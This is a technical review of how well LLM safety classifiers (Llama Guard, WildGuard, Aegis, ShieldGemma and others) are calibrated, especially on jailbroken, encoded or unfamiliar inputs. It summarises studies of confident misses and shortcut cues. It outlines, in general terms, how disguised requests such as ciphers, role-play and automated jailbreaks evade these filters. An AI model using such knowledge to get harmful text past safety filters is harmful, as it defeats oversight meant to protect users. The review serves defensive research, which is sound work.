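# Confidence of LLM safety classifiers under jailbreaks and out-of-domain inputs

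## How a safety classifier turns text into a score and a decision

A safety classifier reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and estimates whether it is harmful. Companies that run chat assistants can place one before the assistant to block dangerous requests, after it to withhold dangerous answers, or both. Many of these classifiers are large language models, usually called guard models, that developers have trained further to label text as safe or unsafe. Each label is based on an unsafe score from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A guard model may miss a harmful request that someone has rewritten so that it no longer resembles the model's training data. Whether the missed request scored just under the threshold or close to zero matters in practice.

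### Reading a score from two words

Llama Guard is a safety classifier that Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built it by fine-tuning a general language model with seven billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Each input contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, and a description of the output format. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates.

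Judging a prompt and judging a response are separate tasks, although one model does both and only the wording of the instruction changes. In one example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives a harmful answer that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a likelier token. In Llama Guard "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the first position of the output already contains the verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, read the score by taking the logits of the label tokens, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, and renormalising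 so that the label probabilities add up to 1. With two labels the unsafe score *s* is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

where *z* stands for a logit. Other guards use other pairs of words, such as "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful", and the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose a prompt gives "safe" a logit of 4 and "unsafe" a logit of 1. Then *s* = 2.72 / (2.72 + 54.60), or about 0.047. The score depends only on the difference between the logits. If the "safe" logit is higher by 6 instead of 3, *s* falls to about 0.002, and if the logits are equal, *s* is 0.5.

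Renormalising discards the total probability that the guard assigned to the two verdict words. A guard that assigns 0.80 to "safe" and 0.04 to "unsafe" gets a score of 0.048. A guard that assigns 0.20 to "safe" and 0.01 to "unsafe" gets the same score, even though the remaining 0.79 is on words that aren't verdicts.

The filter then compares the score with its threshold. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, use 0.5 when they compare guard models, partly because an operator often does not know beforehand what share of the traffic is harmful. With two labels, a threshold of 0.5 amounts to taking the likelier word. The prompt in the example passes. An operator who set the threshold at 0.03 would block it, even though the guard's own label would still be "safe", so the label and the filter's decision are not always the same thing. (Lek and colleagues also built a guard,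 LLaDA-Guard, that works differently: it compares how well the text itself fits each of the two labels and converts the difference into a probability. The thresholding step is unchanged.)

A safety score depends on the model and its instruction as well as on the text being classified. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven models the same safety question in 15 wordings that kept the task and labels the same. The standard deviation of an input's unsafe score across the wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. These were general vision-language models with no special training as guards, and a guard trained on one instruction format may well give steadier scores.

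Some systems do not expose token probabilities. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, could record only the verdict and self-reported confidence of one OpenAI model, because the company's interface hides the probabilities. This is one reason some studies of guards report only verdicts, without scores.

### Confidence, accuracy and recall

Confidence is the probability that the guard gives to the label it chose, which is the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*. A prompt with an unsafe score of 0.047 therefore gets the label "safe" with confidence 0.953. With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5. It can be high for either label, so a guard can label a bomb recipe "safe" with high confidence.

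Accuracy is the share of inputs that the guard labels correctly. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the guard flags.

A classifier can be more accurate than another and still miss more harmful content. Hu tested a set of models on roughly 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B labelled 68% of the items correctly and Llama-3.1-8B labelled 54% correctly, but OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items while Llama missed 8%. Llama's accuracy was lower because it flagged 85% of the benign items. Both are general models that Hu instructed to act as moderators. Among dedicated guards, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, although some of the items ShieldGemma missed fall outside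 its policy, which covers only four types of harm.

Accuracy equals recall on a test set that contains only harmful prompts. This matters when reading results on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests rewritten so that a model or its filter does not treat them as harmful.

### Calibration, and ten invented prompts

A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the labels it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from this. One sorts the *N* predictions into groups by confidence (ten equal intervals is a common choice), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy inside each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

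$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th group and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of predictions in it. An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy agree in every group. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports confidence 1.0 but is right 20% of the time, so its ECE is 0.8, near the maximum of 1.

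In a hypothetical example, a guard flags six of ten harmful prompts and passes the other four, all with confidence 0.95. All ten predictions fall into one group, where accuracy is 0.6 and confidence is 0.95, so ECE is 0.35. If the guard gave the same labels with confidence 0.6, confidence would equal accuracy and ECE would drop to 0.

| | Score of the six flagged prompts | Score of the four passed prompts | ECE | Harmful prompts missed at 0.5 |
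|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 4 |
| After | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |

The guard is now perfectly calibrated on this set, and it misses the same four prompts.

Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfident models, can realistically produce this adjustment. It divides the logits by a single number *T* before computing the probabilities. Going from 0.95 to 0.6 takes a *T* of about 7.3, which is within the range of 2.7 to 9.0 that best fitted Hu's six general models. Liu and colleagues and *UniGuard* (2026) both point out that the method cannot change a label, because dividing two logits by the same positive number never changes which is larger. It also keeps all inputs in the same order when they are ranked by score. Hu's results include a real case similar to the ten prompts. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking despite its 54% miss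 rate.

Some researchers, including Weng and colleagues, compute ECE from the unsafe score instead of from confidence. They compare the average score in each group with the share of inputs that are unsafe. On the ten prompts, this version gives 0.41 before the adjustment and 0.48 after it, so the change that seemed to fix calibration completely now seems to make it slightly worse. ECE figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same version.

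Because ECE is an average, it is also a poor measure of the errors that matter most in filtering. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) warns that an overconfident guard may let harmful content through with a high confidence score. Such an error is a confident miss, meaning that the guard labels a harmful input safe with confidence above 0.9 (an unsafe score below 0.1). Alongside ECE, Lek and colleagues report the share of all inputs that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. This share also includes benign inputs that the guard confidently flags, so it is only an upper limit on the share of confident misses.

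### Measuring the order of the scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether harmful inputs tend to score higher than benign ones, which neither calibration nor recall at a threshold of 0.5 shows. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score does no better than chance.

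Suppose the original ten harmful prompts, six scoring 0.95 and four scoring 0.05, are joined by ten benign prompts that all score 0.02. The harmful prompt scores higher in all 100 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, so AUROC is 1, although the guard misses four of the ten harmful prompts at the usual threshold. If the benign prompts all score 0.10 instead, the four missed prompts score below every benign prompt. The harmful prompt then scores higher in only 60 pairs, and AUROC falls to 0.6. The harmful prompts' scores, labels and ECE are the same in both cases.

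A score can be well calibrated even if it carries no information about individual inputs. Weng and colleagues included a dummy predictor that gave every input a score of 0.403, the share of unsafe examples in their training data. Its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. On both benchmarks, it still had a lower ECE on average than the real models when the real models' scores were averaged over the 15 wordings.

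Guards can also show the opposite mismatch, where the scores rank inputs fairly well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Lek and colleagues tested the smallest ShieldGemma model on SafeRLHF, a benchmark of prompts paired with responses. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which averages performance over all thresholds, was 90.9 out of 100. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, its F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 26.2.

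An operator usually cares about something narrower than AUROC, which is how much harm the filter catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, define this as recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They first choose the threshold *t* so that a small share α of benign inputs scores above it, and then count the harmful inputs that do:

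$$P(s > t \mid \text{benign}) = \alpha, \qquad \text{recall} = P(s > t \mid \text{harmful})$$

Their main results use α = 1%, which allows about 22 false alarms in their set of 2,160 benign conversations. The measure avoids the arbitrary 0.5 threshold and makes it possible to compare guards that score text very differently, but the chosen false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of benign text used to set the threshold. When Weng and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on one benchmark and applied them to another, the actual rate was 16% to 17%.

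### Inputs that differ from the training data

An out-of-domain input is one unlike the guard's training data in topic, form or language. It can present a familiar harm in a new way, such as inside a role-play or with a professional reason attached. Encoding the request in a cipher or other notation changes the form more drastically, because it hides the words that usually signal harm. An input can also be in plain text but contain a kind of harm absent from the guard's training examples, such as an assistant lying about whether a software tool did its work.

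People describe what happens to a guard on such inputs as "confidence collapse", which can mean either that its confidence falls, say from 0.95 to 0.6, or that its confidence stops indicating whether the label is right. The rest of this report uses the second meaning. For example, a guard that reports 0.95 on everything, but is right on 95% of ordinary prompts and 60% of disguised ones, has suffered a collapse even though its confidence never changed. Falling confidence can be a good sign if it falls on the inputs the guard gets wrong, because an operator can send those to a human reviewer.

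Collapse in this sense is defined by confidence and correctness, so it covers two cases that differ in how the missed inputs score relative to benign ones. In a score shift, harmful inputs score lower than usual but still above most benign ones, so a lower threshold can catch them. In a ranking loss, harmful inputs score no higher than ordinary benign ones, so no useful threshold catches them. The four missed prompts at 0.05 would be a score shift if the benign prompts score 0.02 and a ranking loss if they score 0.10. A study therefore cannot distinguish the two cases if it records only verdicts or only the scores of harmful prompts.

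## The first broad audit: nine guard models under jailbreak attacks

Liu and colleagues posted their study of guard-model calibration in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They objected that developers reported how often a guard was right but paid little attention to whether its confidence matched its accuracy. The study only partly supports the claim that jailbreaks make guards overconfident, though later papers cite it as evidence for that claim.

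### Nine guards and twelve datasets

Six of the nine guards judge both prompts and responses: three generations of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard (Defensive and Permissive), and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other three judge only responses. Two come from the makers of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests for testing attacks and defences, and the third is MD-Judge from Shanghai AI Lab. Liu and colleagues left out ShieldGemma because it checks one policy at a time, and commercial moderation services because outsiders cannot directly interpret their scores as probabilities.

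The datasets are seven sets of prompts, four sets of responses and a set of jailbreaks from HarmBench. For each guard and dataset, the team computed ECE by sorting predictions into 15 groups by confidence.

Average expected calibration error (ECE) over the seven prompt datasets ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On responses, MD-Judge had the lowest average, at 11.4%. Every guard's average was above 10%, which Liu and colleagues count as poor. They also plotted the guards' confidences on WildGuardMix, a test set of 1,725 ordinary and adversarial prompts. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most confidences were between 90% and 100%. Aegis Permissive's confidences were more spread out, though values above 90% were still the most common.

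The table gives ECE in per cent for the six guards that judge prompts.

| Guard | Average, seven prompt datasets | Plain HarmBench prompts | Jailbroken HarmBench prompts | Responses to the jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 30.3 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 50.5 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
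| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 59.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 6.3 | 34.9 | 13.1 |

ECE was about 29 points higher on jailbroken prompts than on plain ones for Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard, and 37 points higher for Llama Guard 3. It hardly differed for the original Llama Guard, which already did badly on plain requests, and was lower for both Aegis guards. The plain prompts come from HarmBench's test split and the jailbroken ones from a validation set, so the comparison doesn't show how jailbreaking changed ECE on the same requests.

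### How many misses an ECE value allows

ECE mixes missed harm with false alarms, and overconfidence with hesitation. It still limits what a guard can have done. A wrong verdict with confidence *c* is off by *c*, which can be as much as 1. A correct verdict is off by 1 − *c*, which is at most 0.5 when there are two labels. Sorting predictions into groups can cancel some of these gaps but cannot enlarge them. If *e* is the share of wrong verdicts and *a* = 1 − *e* is the accuracy, then

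$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; e\,\bar c_{\text{wrong}} + (1-e)\,(1-\bar c_{\text{right}}) \;\le\; e + \frac{1-e}{2} \;=\; 1 - \frac{a}{2}$$

where the barred terms are the average confidences of the wrong and the correct verdicts.

The plain HarmBench set contains 239 harmful prompts and no safe ones, so accuracy on it equals recall. Llama Guard's ECE of 68.1% therefore means it caught at most 64% of them. Based on the error rates for the three Llama Guards in an appendix by Liu and colleagues, it actually caught 50.2%.

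Llama Guard missed 49.8% of the prompts, so the misses can contribute at most 49.8 points of ECE, even if the guard was certain every time. The remaining 18.3 points must come from harmful prompts that it correctly flagged, so its average confidence on those was at most 0.64. These correct flags can contribute at most 25.1 points, which leaves at least 43 for the misses and puts their average confidence at 0.86 or higher. On these undisguised requests, Llama Guard was therefore more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right. Some of the prompts ask for copyrighted text or misinformation, so part of the failure may come from the limits of the guard's policy.

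By contrast, most of the calibration error of its successors, Llama Guard 2 and 3, on the same prompts came from harmful prompts that they flagged correctly but with low confidence. Llama Guard 2 missed only 11.3% of the prompts but had an ECE of 30.3%, so at least 19 points came from correct flags. Llama Guard 3 missed 2.1%, and at least 6.7 of its 8.8 points came from correct flags. The results were much the same on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts that are all harmful, where Llama Guard 2 missed 8% and had an ECE of 26.5%. Miss rates can't establish that guards are overconfident in the label "safe" without the confidence scores, though Liu and colleagues take the generally high miss rates across their datasets as a sign of this.

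On datasets that are mostly benign the danger is the reverse, because a low ECE can coexist with very confident misses. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves that *m* confident misses among *N* inputs add at most *m*/*N* to the ECE of the whole set. He tested Prompt-Guard-2, a small Meta classifier that looks for prompt injections, on 60 documents with harmful instructions hidden in them and 778 clean documents. Even if it had missed every attack with complete certainty, the misses could have added only about 7 points. Its ECE on the full set was 6.2%, and on the attacks alone it was 90.7%. (Biswas computes ECE from the attack score, not from confidence in the chosen label, but the limit is the same for both versions.)

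### What WildGuard's 34.9% can show

The jailbreak set has 602 entries, each pairing a rewritten request with a model's response. Several automated attacks produced the prompts, including GCG and AutoDAN, which search for wordings that get past a model's refusals. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on the prompts, which Liu and colleagues call state of the art, but its ECE was 34.9%. They cite this as a warning that a guard can classify well and still have unreliable confidence.

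A reader could easily take 34.9% as a measure of confident misses, but the F1 leaves too few errors for that. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so presumably every prompt in the jailbreak set is harmful, although the paper gives no label counts for it. If so, no flag can be a false alarm, and recall follows from F1 alone:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1} = \frac{0.928}{1.072} \approx 0.866$$

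If all the prompts were harmful, WildGuard missed 13.4% of them. Even if some were benign, at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, because benign prompts that it correctly passed would lower that share without changing its F1 score.

Wrong verdicts can therefore account for at most 13.4 of the 34.9 points. The other 21.5 or more must come from correct verdicts with low confidence. Across all correct verdicts, the average confidence was at most 0.75, and more than a third had a confidence below 0.9. On WildGuardMix, most of WildGuard's confidences were above 0.9, so jailbreaks seem to have noticeably lowered its confidence, even on prompts it classified correctly.

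The figure does not reveal how confident WildGuard was in its misses. Two invented guards with its recall and its ECE show how far apart the possibilities are:

| | Confidence in the 86.6% it flags | Confidence in the 13.4% it misses | Unsafe score of the misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict hesitant | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.483 | 34.9% |
| Every miss certain | 0.752 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 34.9% |

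The less confident guard's misses score just under the usual threshold of 0.5, while the other guard's misses get the lowest possible score. A histogram of scores would show which case is closer to how real guards behave. Liu and colleagues published confidence histograms and reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, for WildGuardMix and the plain HarmBench prompts, but not for the jailbreak set.

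To check whether prompt length explained the high ECE, the researchers split the jailbroken prompts into three length ranges and found high ECE in all of them. For the original Llama Guard, it was 68.4%, 76.5% and 66.2%, from shortest to longest. They concluded that the adversarial rewriting itself was responsible, and suggested that such prompts leave guards uncertain to varying degrees instead of overconfident. Length may still matter somewhat, since Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 49.6% on the shortest prompts to 33.4% on the longest.

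Lek and colleagues cite the study for the claim that guards are "miscalibrated and overconfident under jailbreaks". WildGuard's result doesn't establish overconfidence, but the original Llama Guard's ECE of 69.3% gives some evidence of it. Confidence in a correct verdict can be off by at most 0.5, so the average gap can reach 69.3% only if the wrong verdicts had an average confidence of at least 0.69. Llama Guard must also have got at least 39% of the prompts wrong. An average confidence of 0.69 is well below the 0.9 that defines a confident miss here, though the real average may have been much higher.

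All of this assumes that the ECE values, F1 scores and error rates come from the same verdicts, which two results make somewhat doubtful. First, a guard that is overconfident in every group of predictions cannot have an ECE above its error rate. Liu and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3 as overconfident on WildGuardMix, but its ECE there was 20.5%, while its published error rates imply that it got 17.7% of the prompts wrong. Second, temperature scaling, which they used to soften the scores, slightly lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE on the plain HarmBench prompts, from 30.3% to 29.4%. Softening should normally have raised the ECE if most of it came from correct flags made with low confidence. An unusual spread of scores could explain both results, as could a difference in how the team read the verdicts for the error rates and for ECE.

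### Prompts, responses and the models that wrote them

The guards were better calibrated on responses to the jailbreaks than on the jailbroken prompts. For the six guards that judge both, the mean ECE was 50.8% on prompts and 20.5% on responses. The paper's prompt average of 54.0% leaves out WildGuard. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a jailbroken prompt departs further from a guard's training data than the response it produces. This is plausible because an attack distorts the wording of the request, while a successful answer may still be ordinary text that is recognisably harmful.

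The mix of labels probably also contributes. A related version of the response set contains 326 safe and 270 harmful responses, while the prompts are presumably all harmful. Suppose a guard misses 40% of harmful texts and never flags a safe one. It would be wrong on 40% of the prompts but only 18% of the responses. If it was always confident, its ECE would be more than twice as high on the prompts, even though it handled both kinds of text the same way.

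Calibration on responses also depended on which model had written them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. Llama Guard 2's ranged from 5.8% on Qwen's responses to 39.4% on Zephyr's. Liu and colleagues point to training data as the reason. Llama Guard was trained on responses from internal Llama models and Aegis on responses from Mistral, whereas WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers were trained on responses from a wider range of models and did better. Even so, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's.

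Differences in difficulty may explain part of this. The team also tested the guards on responses from GPT-4, and all nine had an ECE of 0.0%. They attribute this to the attacks mostly failing against GPT-4 and producing clear refusals, which are easy to label. Llama 2 may have refused often too. Llama Guard's F1 on Llama 2's responses was only 44.4%, the lowest of the ten models, and a low F1 can easily occur alongside a low ECE when few responses are harmful. The samples are also small, with 69 responses from Llama 2 and 45 from Solar. Dividing so few responses into 15 confidence groups makes ECE noisy and tends to inflate it, which is why Hu pooled his benchmarks before computing it.

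### A temperature fitted on another dataset

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores without retraining the guards. They used temperature scaling, which needs labelled examples to choose the temperature. They chose it on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are safe but resemble unsafe ones, and applied it to every other dataset. On XSTest, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. On HarmBench, it fell only from 68.1% to 66.7% for the plain prompts and from 69.3% to 65.6% for the jailbroken ones.

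Accuracy explains much of the difference. Going by the error rates Liu and colleagues published, Llama Guard was right on about 84% of XSTest prompts and half of the plain HarmBench prompts. A temperature that lowers confidence to about 84% therefore leaves it far too high on HarmBench. An extremely high temperature would push every confidence towards 0.5, close to the guard's 50.2% accuracy on HarmBench, and ECE would drop close to zero. But the labels wouldn't change, so Llama Guard would still miss the same 119 prompts.

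Fitting the temperature on data similar to the test prompts helped more. With 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the temperature fitted on XSTest reduced it to 26.0%. An operator facing a new kind of jailbreak will not usually have labelled examples of it.

Contextual calibration needs no labels. It measures how strongly a guard's scores favour one label when the input is blank, and corrects every score accordingly. Most of the guards favour "safe", so the correction pushes their scores towards "unsafe". It lowered Llama Guard 2's ECE on the jailbroken prompts from 59.6% to 35.0%, a much larger improvement than temperature scaling gave on those prompts. But any push towards "unsafe" will tend to lower ECE on a dataset in which everything is harmful. For WildGuard, the correction cut ECE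 from 6.3% to 0.1% on the plain HarmBench prompts but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 69% of the prompts are safe.

### Guards measured since

Lek and colleagues have measured the widest range of newer guards, using seven datasets, none of which is a dedicated jailbreak set. Average ECE was 12.7% for Llama Guard 4, 12.6% for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 11.8% for IBM's five-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. The three sizes of ShieldGemma, which Liu and colleagues had left out, ranged from 11.9% to 19.8%. Llama Guard 3 had 9.5%, so newer guards have not been consistently better calibrated than older ones.

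The highest ECE in the audit, 65.4%, came from a two-billion-parameter Granite Guardian on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The model wrongly flagged 72% of them.

Lek and colleagues also report negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors far more heavily than ECE does. Each input's score is −ln of the probability the guard gave the correct label, so an error made with confidence 0.6 scores 0.9 and one made with confidence 0.999 scores 6.9. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69, against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3, although their ECE values were only about three points apart. Llama Guard 4 must have made some errors with extreme confidence, but the average does not show whether these were misses or false alarms.

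The two studies report different ECEs for guards that both tested. For Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues report 13.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, 14.5% on ToxicChat and 13.9% on XSTest, while Lek and colleagues report 7.1%, 7.7% and 7.7%. Both describe the same version of ECE, so the gap probably comes from details such as prompt templates or the handling of long inputs. A difference of a few points between guards tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

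Hu tested Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis on the same items and found an average ECE of 13% on benchmarks with no documented overlap with the guards' training data. One of the seven benchmarks is WildGuard's collection of adversarial and jailbreak-style prompts, but it supplies only about 200 of the items. *Guarding the Meaning* reports ECE on the BeaverTails response dataset for guards retrained to score reworded texts more consistently. The retraining cut the ECE of the Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the larger Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of about 23%.

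Two other papers report ECE figures that look comparable but measure something else. *CorrectGuard* (2026) covers Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, but its ECE values are for separate models that predict whether a guard's verdict is right. *ProbGuard* (2026) compares the scores of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard with an estimate of how likely a model is to go on to produce an unsafe response. A guard can score badly on this measure even when its confidence in its own labels is well calibrated.

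## Confident verdicts from a few words: default answers and shortcuts

Liu and colleagues looked for a cause of the poor calibration by sending six guards a prompt containing only a space, then one containing only the word "unsafe". In a third test, the guards judged a blank response to a blank prompt. The table gives the probability of the label "safe" in per cent.

| Guard | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" | Blank response to a blank prompt |
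|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 73.1 |
| Aegis Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 53.1 |
| Aegis Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 29.4 |

WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, and Llama Guard 2 gave it 98.9%. Aegis Defensive gave it 29.4%, so it labelled the prompt unsafe. When both the prompt and the response were blank, the three guards that judge only responses gave "safe" probabilities from 89.3% to 98.8%.

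Liu and colleagues say the single word can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe". In their figures, only two of the six guards, Llama Guard and Aegis Permissive, switched from "safe" for the space to "unsafe" for the word. Aegis Defensive had already chosen "unsafe" for the space, and the other three chose "safe" for both.

The word did change WildGuard's output. The gap between its two logits, which is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, was 5.3 in favour of "safe" for the space and 2.4 for the word. That is a fall of 2.9, compared with only 1.4 for Aegis Defensive. WildGuard kept its label because its initial gap was large enough to still favour "safe" after the fall.

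### An answer for text without familiar signs

Both inputs are harmless, so a confident "safe" is the right label for them. But the test suggests that a guard may respond in much the same way to a blank and to harmful text in which it recognises nothing, such as a request in a cipher. WildGuard would then very confidently miss the harm, passing the text with an unsafe score of about 0.005.

This is a hypothesis that Liu and colleagues did not test on harmful requests. A guard may have learned that empty messages are harmless, in which case the 99.5% reflects that training rather than a default for all unfamiliar inputs. A disguised request also contains many words, some of which may change the score. WildGuard's verdicts on jailbroken HarmBench prompts were often low-confidence, so those prompts presumably still contained something that affected its score.

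If the hypothesis holds, lowering the threshold may not help much. Contextual calibration, the correction based on blank inputs, divides each label's probability by its value for a blank. For WildGuard, those values are 0.005 for "unsafe" and 0.995 for "safe", so the corrected label is "unsafe" whenever the original unsafe probability *s* is above 0.005. This correction sharply raised WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's mostly benign moderation dataset, which suggests that many benign prompts there score above 0.005. A threshold low enough to catch a harmful request at the default score would flag those prompts too.

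The worry that classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs is older than guard models. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of it for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If one multiplies an input *x* by an ever larger number α, it eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the fastest-growing logits grow equally fast, the gap between them widens without limit, and for almost every *x* the confidence approaches 1:

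$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is the logit of label *k*. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because a gap that grows without limit still does so when divided by a fixed number. However, the proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It does not directly apply to text from a fixed vocabulary either.

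Later experiments found almost the opposite. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each label in its training data. In the image networks examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended increasingly on terms that don't vary with the input.

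That mechanism could plausibly produce a default answer, but with low confidence. If a guard learned from equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, its score would drift towards 0.5. The score would drift to 0.005 only if one training prompt in 200 were harmful, whereas 44% of the prompts in WildGuard's test set are. Kang and colleagues also used only one text dataset and found that adversarial inputs did not follow the pattern.

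A guard could also default to a confident "safe" because it has learned that text without certain words is usually benign. Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and words that signal harm appear in 990 of the harmful ones and 50 of the benign ones. Of the 960 prompts without these words, 950 are benign, so a guard that relies only on the words should label any text without them "safe" with confidence of about 0.99. It would be well calibrated on text like its training data, but badly wrong once people write harmful requests without those words.

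### Responses judged by their prompts

Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix and replaced every response with a space. An empty response contains nothing harmful, so the prompt should not affect the verdict. For Llama Guard 3, the average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The figures were 62.1% and 29.0% for Llama Guard, and 63.0% and 21.5% for Llama Guard 2. The guards were largely classifying the prompt, although they were instructed to classify the response.

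Lek and colleagues ran a similar test with real responses and newer guards. They tested 250 safe responses, each once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses judged "unsafe" rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and responses.

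All of these errors are false alarms. A guard that relies on the prompt might also miss a harmful answer, such as the advice to steal a tiger, when the question is innocent, but neither team tested for this.

### Why a one-word target rewards shortcuts

Lek and colleagues argue that such failures follow from how developers train guards. A standard guard learns to predict a one-word verdict for each example. Any feature that separates the safe training texts from the unsafe ones will reduce its training error, including a telltale phrase or the phrase's usual position. Training doesn't reward the guard for considering the rest of the text. A feature that separates the training texts in this way but isn't what makes a text harmful is called a shortcut.

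A shortcut is hard to unlearn because a guard learns little from examples it already scores correctly. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, the size of the gradient on the gap between the logits equals the error in the example's score. A harmful prompt that scores 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.5. Once a trigger word has raised the score to 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, and the guard learns little more from that prompt about why the request is harmful. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) offers the same intuition for reasoning models trained to refuse harmful requests: simple cues are enough to meet a narrow training target early, which leaves little signal for learning to recognise harmful intent.

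To look for shortcuts, Lek and colleagues revealed each XSTest prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and recomputed the unsafe score after each step. They expected a harmful prompt's score to rise gradually as evidence accumulated, but existing guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when one short fragment appeared. The scores of LLaDA-Guard, their own guard, changed more smoothly.

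A jump does not prove that a guard is using a shortcut, because a single word can decide whether a request is harmful. A question about how to kill a mosquito could be about killing a person until its last word. Stronger evidence comes from a request for someone's credit card details, where moving the key phrase could reverse the verdict although the request stayed essentially the same. In a larger test, the team placed the decisive phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added harmless filler. Several guards became much less accurate when the phrase came early in a long prompt. The results of both experiments are published only as curves, without numerical values.

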